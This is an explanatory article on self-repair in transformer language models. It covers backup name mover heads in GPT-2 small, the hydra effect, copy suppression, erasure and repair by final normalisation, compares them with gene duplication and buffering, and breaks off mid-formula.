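# Backup heads, self-repair and the hydra effect compared with gene duplication

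## Attention heads, genes and the practice of removing parts

In research on language models, self-repair is the partial recovery of a model's output after a researcher disables one of its components. Later components immediately compensate for part of the lost contribution, without further training. Similarly, when geneticists delete a gene, the organism sometimes functions much as before because other genes reduce the effect of the loss, an effect called buffering. Often the compensating gene is related to the deleted one through an old duplication. How much the two effects have in common depends on how each system works, and explaining that requires some terms from both fields.

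### How a transformer completes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how a small transformer, GPT-2 small, completes one type of sentence. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary".

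The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; here each name is a single token. It then turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and from then on the components of the model only ever add to it. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP layer, and both take the running sum as input and add a new vector to it:

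state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, so 144 heads in all.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. At the final "to", a head assigns a weight to each position so far, takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, transforms it and adds the result to the residual stream at "to". One pair of matrices sets the weights (where to copy from) and another pair sets the transformation (what to copy). A head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" can bring that name to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function and multiplies the outputs by a second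 matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

After the last layer, the model divides the vector by a measure of the vector's size (the final normalisation), then multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits to probabilities. Differences between logits matter more than their absolute values. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

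Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit of "Mary" is very nearly a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes it as one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the starting vector, so a researcher can read off how much each head adds to the score. The decomposition is exact only while the divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed. That divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one component rescales what all the others contribute, even if none of them has changed.

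The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them all together by gradient descent. The training program computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, a single measure of error, and then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in the training text, and it contains no term for any particular head.

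A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Its activations, the numbers that the weights produce from a given input, vary from one sentence to the next. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an exception, in which a model repaired a damaged copy of itself by editing the copy's weights. The copy then solved problems that it had been failing. Self-repair, as the term is used here, does not change the weights. If a later head contributes more after an earlier one is removed, the same weights have processed a different input.

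### Three ways to ablate

An ablation replaces a component's output while the model runs, without changing the weights. The choice of replacement matters more than one might expect.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the simplest method and also the crudest, because the component may never produce that output. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

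Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies, so the choice of set matters. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences of the Mary-and-John type, the average would still have encoded the fact that one name occurs twice, which is most of the information required for the task. They instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

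Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one it produced on another input. The replacement is therefore a value that occurs in practice, but a single replacement can be unreliable because the result depends on which input the researcher drew. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 other prompts and averaged the effects. Mean ablation instead averages the activations first and then measures one effect.

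All three methods remove information about the actual input and also insert false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. If a head has been copying "Mary" and a researcher swaps in its output from a sentence about Alice, the model loses "Mary" but also receives "Alice", which causes some of the damage. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from another such method must come from spoofing. On the Mary-and-John task, the damage under their method was, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation.

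The usual ablation methods tend to overstate how much the model needs a component, and they remove uneven amounts of signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares an ablation to an unmeasured drug dose. In the paper's true-or-false task, the same zero or mean ablation could weaken a neuron's signal on one statement and reverse it on another. Two studies that report different amounts of compensation may therefore have altered the signal by different amounts.

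### Direct and total effect

There are two ways to measure how much a component matters, and most of what follows depends on distinguishing them. We can illustrate them with a toy network that has an early component A and a later component B, whose input includes A's output. Both add to the logit of "Mary", and normalisation has no effect.

| | A adds | B adds | Logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
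| Intact network | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A ablated, B held at its old value | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A ablated, B free to respond | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The direct effect of A is what it adds to the logit with everything else held fixed. Here it is 2.0, the drop from 3.0 to 1.0. The total effect is the change in the output when the researcher ablates A and lets the rest of the network respond. Here the logit falls by only 0.5. The self-repair is the difference of 1.5, which B has made up.

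B might not respond in this direction. If B depended on A's output, its contribution might fall to zero, and the total effect would then be a drop of 3.0, larger than the direct effect. A component that only prepares information for later components can have a large total effect with no direct effect.

A small total effect does not show how the compensation came about. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a two-term model, y = x + f, where x is the early component's contribution and f is the later one's. Suppose x is 2 in the intact network and 0 after ablation. If f always equals −x, the output is 0 both before and after ablation, because the later component was already cancelling the earlier one. If f is 0 when x is 2 and becomes 2 when x is 0, the output is 2 both before and after. The total effect is zero in both cases, but the later component replaces the early one's contribution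 only in the second.

### Genes, knockouts and duplicates

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can use to make a product, usually a protein. To express a gene for a protein, the cell copies it into messenger RNA and builds the protein from that copy. A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same body carry nearly the same genes but express them in different amounts. A cell can also raise or lower a gene's expression when conditions change.

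Geneticists learn what a gene does much as interpretability researchers learn what an attention head does, by removing it and observing what goes wrong. A knockout inactivates the gene by altering its DNA, for example with CRISPR-Cas9. A knockdown leaves the gene in place but reduces its expression, typically by destroying or blocking its messenger RNA, so some product usually remains. Geneticists call a gene essential if an organism cannot survive or reproduce without it, though whether a gene is essential depends on conditions. For example, a microbe may need a gene for making a nutrient only when its food lacks that nutrient.

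An ablation lasts for one run of the model and leaves its weights unchanged, whereas a gene knockout alters the organism's DNA. That change persists as the organism grows and can pass to its offspring. Cells also have time to respond to a missing gene by changing the expression of other genes, while a transformer can respond only in the layers between the ablated component and the output.

Duplication is a mutation that leaves a genome with an extra copy of a gene, a longer stretch of DNA or even every chromosome. It can happen when paired chromosomes exchange segments of unequal length, so that one ends up with two copies of a gene and the other with none. Paralogs are genes in one genome that descend from a single gene by duplication. They begin as near-identical copies and then accumulate their own mutations, so two paralogs may do the same job, overlapping jobs or quite different ones.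 Where the jobs still overlap, knocking out one paralog may do much less visible harm than knocking out a gene with no relatives.

### A part that matters, and a removal that does not

In both fields, removing a part that seems important often has surprisingly little effect. A gene may seem important because its sequence has barely changed over long stretches of evolution, or because its protein catalyses a reaction the cell depends on, yet the knockout can still grow almost normally.

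Ferrando and colleagues note that early studies could remove a large share of a language model's attention heads without much loss of performance. This may only mean that many heads do little, but McGrath and colleagues found evidence that later layers compensate for an ablated one. They expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt whatever depends on it. In a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. They traced the gap to later layers, including attention layers that contributed more after an earlier one was ablated, and named this response the hydra effect. Wang and colleagues had already found "backup name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the name when the heads that normally copy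 it are ablated. They also found that the model still did the task well after they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models compensate for damaged attention heads. The researchers damaged ten heads in Pythia-410M, a small research model, by rounding their weights very coarsely. The heads' combined direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's preference for the right name fell by only 0.54. Bigger models compensate less. When the researchers ablated enough heads to remove half a logit of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family remained about 0.38 logits short.

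Ahmad and colleagues observe that researchers rely on ablation to find the components behind a behaviour and to check whether a model has really unlearned something. If other components compensate, researchers will underestimate what the removed one did. A geneticist runs the same risk when concluding that a gene has no function because an organism is healthy without it.

Whatever compensates for a missing part could be a near-copy of it, a different part with an overlapping job, or something that was opposing it and now has less to oppose. It may respond to the loss, or it may have been doing the same thing all along.

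It is not obvious why compensation exists. McGrath and colleagues remark that the hydra effect protects a model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use, which looks like a waste of parameters. Genes do suffer damage in nature, but this does not mean that evolution favoured spare copies because they serve as backups.

Gene duplication copies a DNA sequence, and reproduction passes the copies on. When one attention head carries on the work of a removed head, the behaviour persists, but this alone does not show that anything was copied or inherited from the removed head.

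## Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried to find all the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They came across backup heads while checking whether their list was complete.

### The task and the circuit

Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The indirect object is Mary, who receives something, and the subject is John, the giver, whose name appears twice. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random first names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of the sentences. The 3.56 mentioned above is the gap between these two logits, called the logit difference.

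A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice and writing down the one that is left. The researchers argued that the model does something similar using a circuit, a subset of its components that together produce one behaviour. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. Each head is labelled by its layer and then its place in that layer, both counted from zero, so head 10.7 is in the second-to-last layer.

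| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary-and-John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copied information to signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the final "to", where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
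| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Become the main contributors to the logit difference once the name movers are gone |

The researchers worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, held the other heads at their original values, and measured the change in logit difference. This method, path patching, comes close to measuring a head's direct effect, but the MLP layers can still respond to the replacement.

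Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed many names through each head's copying matrices. The original name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

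Replacing the output of heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whatever they attend to. With the sign of their matrices reversed, they passed the copying test 98% of the time. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) later used only the heads' weights to class the three name movers as copying names and these two as suppressing them.

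The name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads to select the right name. When the researchers gave the S-inhibition heads outputs from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles, the name movers attended to "John", and the logit difference went from 3.55 in favor of "Mary" to 3.16 in favor of "John".

### Ablating the name movers

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do much the same thing, so the researchers worried that they had overlooked some name movers. They mean-ablated the three they had found, all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, even though these heads raise the logit of "Mary".

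The researchers then repeated the path patching search in the damaged model. Heads that had made only a slight positive contribution before were now the main contributors. Some were S-inhibition heads, which they had already classified. Of the rest, they kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2% and named them backup name mover heads. They call this choice arbitrary and report that the exact selection hardly affects the circuit's behavior.

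They also looked at what these eight heads do when nothing is ablated:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resemble name movers. They attend to the indirect object and copy it.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. This raises both logits, so it adds little to the difference between them.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies that.
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The main text of the paper describes it as copying the subject, while the appendix describes its contribution as negative.

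So only half of the backup heads look like spare name movers. The others did something different before the ablation, and this turns out to be a poor guide to how much they matter afterwards. In another test, Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself, with every head outside it ablated, and removed its heads one after another. Without the name movers, the circuit had a logit difference of 2.11. Removing six of the backup heads as well brought this down to 0.81. The largest single drop, 0.42, came from head 11.2, which had favoured the wrong name in the intact model. (The size of each drop may depend on the order of removal.)

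A head's layer also limits which ablations it can respond to. Heads in the same layer read the same input and work in parallel, so ablating 9.6 and 9.9 cannot change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. Only the later MLP layers and the final normalisation can treat that output differently after the ablation. The four backup heads in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, but not to the loss of 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9 come after all three name movers.

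Wang and colleagues did not know why the model compensates. They suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, though they thought training was unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts.

### When is a circuit complete?

Backup heads make this kind of explanation harder to verify. The obvious check, which Wang and colleagues call faithfulness, is to run the circuit alone and compare it with the whole model. Their circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87% of the full value. But a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1, so this check doesn't reveal that the backup heads are missing.

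They explain the difficulty with a toy example. Suppose a network runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and combines their results with an OR operation, so that it gives the right answer if either circuit does. A researcher who has found only C₁ will see that it performs as well as the whole network and may conclude that the explanation is complete. The mistake shows up only when the researcher removes C₁ from both the explanation and the network. Nothing is left of the explanation, but the network still gives the right answer through C₂.

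The completeness criterion turns this into a general test. Let M be the model, C the proposed circuit and K any set of heads in C. Write F for the average logit difference. The incompleteness score for K is then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and a complete circuit should have a low score for every K. In other words, the circuit has to match the model when both are intact and also when both have suffered the same damage.

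A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers first tried random subsets and then whole classes, such as all the name movers. The full circuit had low scores on both and the smaller circuit did not, so adding the extra heads had brought the circuit closer to the model. They then searched for bad cases by repeatedly drawing ten heads at random from those still in the circuit and removing the one that most widened the gap between circuit and model. This search found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

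One of the sets from this search combined two name movers (9.6 and 9.9) with two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous token head (2.2). Most of the sets mixed classes in this way, so Wang and colleagues could not tell what their circuit was missing. They had found eight backup heads by ablating a single class. Ablating other combinations evidently changes the model in other ways, which the 26 heads do not account for.

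### How head 10.7 suppresses copied words

Ablating the name movers changed the negative heads as well as the backup heads. The negative heads opposed "Mary" less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to contribute positively to the logit difference. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained why.

On ordinary web text, head 10.7 performs copy suppression, which means it lowers the logit of a word that the model is already predicting and that occurs earlier in the text. It does this only when both conditions hold. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more probable.

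The head's weights are suited to copy suppression. It attends more to earlier tokens that match the prediction already in the residual stream. In a simplified test with one predicted token at a time, the head favoured that same token over the rest of the vocabulary in 95.72% of cases. For 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token made its logit one of the ten most reduced. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output probabilities.

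Copy suppression usually helps the model, since repeating an earlier word is often a mistake. It also makes the model less confident, and removing the direct effect of 10.7 changes the model from overconfident on average to underconfident. In the Mary-and-John sentence, however, the right answer is a repeated word. The name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads respond by lowering its logit, but not by enough to change the answer.

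This makes the negative heads counterweights, components that oppose an earlier component's signal in the intact network. Ablating the name movers largely removes the prediction of "Mary" from the residual stream, which leaves the negative heads little to suppress. To confirm this, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers. The heads then no longer singled out "Mary", and the gap between their attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. A head that attends equally to both names lowers both logits, which has little effect on the difference between them.

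The same thing happens between the two negative heads, so a negative head can also have a backup. Once 10.7 has lowered a word's logit, 11.10 has less to suppress. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress more.

### What the 39% measures

McDougall and colleagues also estimated how much of the self-repair on this task comes from the negative heads. They ablated the name movers and recorded what each later attention head contributed to the logit difference before and after. A head's share of the self-repair is

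(its contribution after − its contribution before) ÷ (the sum of the same change over all later heads)

Together, 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of the net change among the later heads. This is not the fraction of the name movers' contribution that they replaced. The result is for one task in one small model. The paper is also inconsistent about which name movers were ablated. The text describes removing all three, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9. Removing 10.0 could not have affected 10.7 in either case, because both heads are in layer 10.

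The other 61% comes from heads that work differently. Using 141 names, McDougall and colleagues found that when a name mover copies a name, its output makes later negative heads attend to that name more and later backup heads attend to it less. Without the name movers, the negative heads attend to "Mary" less, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it. Both changes raise the logit difference, but only the backup heads do so by copying the name.

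It is less clear what holds the backup heads back in the intact model. Most of them hardly changed when the researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary". They must respond to some other information in that output, which the researchers could not identify. The negative heads do respond to the prediction of "Mary", but even for them it is only part of the signal.

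### What the small drop hides

The 5% drop is therefore the net result of the name movers no longer contributing, some other heads doing more of the same work, and the negative heads doing less to oppose it.

If ablating a component also reduces the opposition from other components, the damage can look small even if none of them takes over the ablated one's job, as in the two-term model of McGrath and colleagues. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) counts this reduced opposition as self-repair too.

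There was also new activity on the Mary-and-John task. In a re-analysis with its own prompts and ablations, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while the logit difference fell by about 11%. So the backup heads do compensate considerably, but we can't tell how much from the size of the overall drop, because weaker opposition could produce the same figure.

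The mixture probably varies between models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family. The one active negative head there attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of the wrong name, which is more useful than what its counterparts in the small model do. Since this head does not oppose the right answer, ablating the name movers should not restore part of the right answer's logit by weakening that opposition, as it does with head 10.7 in the small model.

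### Backup heads on ordinary text

The original paper already contained some evidence that backup heads are active even when no other head has failed, although the word "backup" suggests otherwise. Four of the eight heads attended to the indirect object and copied it before any ablation. Wang and colleagues also ran the model on random token sequences that repeat halfway through, where the model can predict the second half by copying the first. Most of the backup heads helped predict the next token there, as did most of the name movers.

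Rushing and Nanda later ran GPT-2 small on more general text and saw that backup heads can move names even when nothing is ablated. They do not report how often this happens, so we cannot tell whether it is a large part of what these heads do.

They also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to move names. This intervention is drastic, equivalent to zero ablating everything between the two groups, but it suggests that both groups respond to the same input. Rushing and Nanda propose that some signal in the residual stream indicates that a name has to be moved. The name movers usually respond first and clear the signal. If they are missing, the signal remains for a later head to act on. This can only be part of the explanation, because backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the first two name movers.

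A more general reason to be careful with the label is that Wang and colleagues named the heads after what they do in one kind of sentence, and heads often do the same thing in other kinds. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues compared the Mary-and-John task with one that requires recalling the colour of an object from a list. The model relied mainly on 32 heads for the two tasks combined, and 25 of these were among the most important in both, including the main mover heads.

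"Backup" therefore best describes a head's role on a particular sentence. Head 10.10 is a backup on the Mary-and-John sentence because its contribution there grows when 9.6 and 9.9 are missing. On another sentence, the same head, with the same weights, may be one of the heads that normally do the task.

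## How much a network repairs itself, and by what means

The Mary-and-John experiments cover one kind of sentence, mostly in one small model. To find out how common self-repair is elsewhere, researchers need a measure that works for any component and any text.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair for a single attention head, using the logit of the token that actually comes next in the text:

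self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in that logit when the researcher ablates the head and lets the rest of the network respond, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If nothing else responds, the two changes are equal and self-repair is zero.

For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation with unrelated text, so the replacement output usually adds almost nothing to this particular token, and ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, then

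self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

and the rest of the network has made up 60% of the loss.

The meaning of negative self-repair depends on the head's direct effect. If a head normally lowers the logit, later components compensate for its removal by lowering the logit again, so self-repair is negative. But if the head normally raises the logit, negative self-repair means that removing it lowered the logit by more than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head.

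### Ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues had earlier measured compensation for whole layers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). They resample-ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn and recorded how much each of the other layers added to the logit of the token that the intact model thought most likely.

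In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. To combine these responses, the researchers defined the compensatory effect of ablating attention layer m:

CE = Σ ΔDE(attention layer l), for l from m + 1 to L, + Σ ΔDE(MLP layer l), for l from m to L

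L is the number of layers, and ΔDE is now a layer's direct effect in the damaged model minus its direct effect in the intact one. The second sum starts at m because each layer's MLP comes after its attention heads. An attention layer whose direct effect rises from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 to the total, and so does an MLP layer whose direct effect rises from −1.0 to −0.4.

McGrath and colleagues then compared the compensatory effect with the ablated layer's direct effect across all the prompts. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. The slope of the line measures how much of the lost logit was restored, which was about 70% in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. The slope was below one at every layer after the 13th, so these ablations still lowered the logit on average.

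The source of the compensation changed with depth. After ablations in earlier layers, other attention layers made up for much of the loss. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLP layers that had been lowering the logit. So although McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% figure to the hydra effect, it mostly reflects MLP layers lowering the logit less, and is little evidence that later attention layers take over the work.

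The model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation.

### Erasure and replacement

These two kinds of response correspond to the two cases of the two-term model, y = x + f. McGrath and colleagues call the first erasure, where f always equals −x, and the second self-repair, where f replaces x only when x is missing. Rushing and Nanda's measure counts both as self-repair.

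Both functions hide the importance of x, because its total effect is zero and it therefore appears to do nothing. The direct effect alone is also misleading, because it is the same in both cases even though the network cancels all of it under erasure. Telling the cases apart requires looking at what f does in the intact network.

The two functions also need different information. A later component can erase x just by reading it and subtracting it, but to replace x once it is gone, the component needs another source for the same value. Attention heads often have one, because the words of the prompt remain at earlier positions and a later head can copy "Mary" from there again.

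### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer of attention heads is a drastic change, and factual questions are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated heads one at a time in Pythia-1B while it processed a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset. For many heads, the logit of the correct next token fell by less than the head's direct effect. They found the same pattern in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, mainly in the later layers. Because most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they compared models on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most.

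The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Across 5,000 tokens per head in Pythia-410M, the network made up, on average, for part of the loss from removing head 22.11 or head 20.6. On individual tokens, it could make up for almost none of the loss or more than all of it. When it made up for more than all of it, the model predicted the correct token better without the head. For other heads, such as 20.14, the direct effect was almost useless for predicting what ablation would do.

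Rushing and Nanda conclude that simple rules such as "late heads are 70% repaired" can't be right. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues report is an average relation for whole layers on one kind of question, so it shouldn't be applied to a single head on a single token.

Circuits are easier to find because repair is incomplete. A few heads matter far more than the rest on any given task, so an important head will usually still stand out even if repair halves its measured effect. The risk of error is greater for heads of moderate importance, which a researcher may wrongly include or leave out if the network compensates for some more than others.

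### Repair by the final normalisation

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, which is odd because almost nothing comes after them that could compensate. Pythia models run a layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda showed that this normalisation can produce self-repair by itself.

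Let r be the final residual stream vector, w the direction that determines the token's logit, and S the divisor in the normalisation, which is proportional to the length of r. Ignoring constants,

logit = (r · w) / S

Ablating the head changes r by some vector ΔH and the divisor from S to S′. Measured with the old divisor, the change in the head's direct effect is ΔDE = (ΔH · w) / S. The new logit is therefore

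(r · w + ΔH · w) / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Subtracting ΔDE as well gives the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributed 0.5. With the divisor fixed, ablation would leave 9.5. If the vector shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit is instead 9.69, and the self-repair is 0.19, or 38% of the head's contribution. If the vector shrinks by 5%, the logit is 9.5/0.95 = 10, so the repair is complete even though no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda found that the vector shrank by about 5% after they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M.

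The vector tends to shrink because the outputs of different components often point in similar directions. Removing a head whose output roughly aligns with the rest of the residual stream shortens the total, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor fell in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

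This kind of repair makes the model more confident in whatever prediction is left, but does not restore any lost information. Rushing and Nanda first shift the logits so that they average zero, which does not affect the probabilities. A smaller divisor then scales up all the logits by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If an ablation has made "John" more probable than "Mary", the normalisation can only increase John's lead.

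Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers and models. This figure is easy to misread:

- It covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most.
- The researchers counted negative percentages as 0 and percentages above 100 as 100, because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. An average of 30% could therefore mean complete repair on three tokens in ten and none on the others.
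- The percentage is a share of the direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair. If a head contributes 0.5, the total self-repair is 0.3 and normalisation supplies 0.15 of it, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

They themselves treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters and not as a precise measurement.

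Later studies found a smaller role for normalisation in other settings. When Gong and colleagues kept the divisors in GPT-2 small at their original values, the backup heads still gained about 80% of the importance they usually gain when the name movers are missing, so normalisation can't be the source of the backup effect. Ahmad and colleagues checked four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and attributed at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation. However, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a statement of the opposite truth value, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as zero ablation does. The estimates may therefore differ because of the method as well as the model.

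Backup heads respond more specifically than normalisation, which responds to any change in the vector's length. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that matched the name movers in depth and in how much damage their removal did. Removing these matched sets picked out the known backup heads no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found something similar in an image model. It compared ablating a block of layers with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed, and found that compensation depended on the content of the change rather than its size.

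### Anti-erasure

A later component may erase only part of an earlier component's effect. Suppose an early component P adds x to a logit and a later component N responds by adding −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. If a researcher zero-ablates P, N's −0.7x disappears too. P's direct effect was x, but the logit falls by only 0.3x, so the self-repair is 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

This repair happens only if N responds to P. If a third component drives both, removing P leaves N's −0.7x in place and the logit falls by the full x.

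The copy suppression heads in GPT-2 small contribute to self-repair by lowering the correct token's logit less after an ablation, and so do some MLP neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and selected the tokens on which that layer compensated most. The neuron that contributed most to this compensation had usually been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model, and it lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so its total effect would not have revealed the neuron's opposing effect.

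A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of the cases studied, a single neuron restored at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8. The neurons involved change with the text. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

Anti-erasure is only part of what MLP layers do after an ablation. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed their contributions slightly, and many of these changes cancelled out. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron typically opposed the correct token in the intact model, so the others on the list must have compensated in some other way.

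Erasure may be more widespread in newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. The measure is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, neighbouring layers typically scored between −0.3 and −0.15, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written. Layers further apart did not show this opposition. Most of the opposition came from the MLPs, and in OLMo 7B it emerged somewhere between 5% and 21% of the way through training.

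To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, the researchers changed the strength of the earlier layer's output as the next layer received it. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it could make the next layer add something in the missing direction, especially early in the network. The next layer almost completely cancelled some directions and reinforced others.

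GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. Much of what we know about self-repair comes from GPT-2, so we may be underestimating how much newer models rely on erasure. But Patrawala and colleagues compared whole vectors rather than contributions to the correct token's logit, so we cannot convert their figures directly into amounts of self-repair.

### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues measured all of these mechanisms together, on sentences of the Mary-and-John type. They zero-ablated heads that find and copy the name, and divided the result as follows:

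damage to the output = direct effect removed − reduced suppression − response of other components − effect of normalisation

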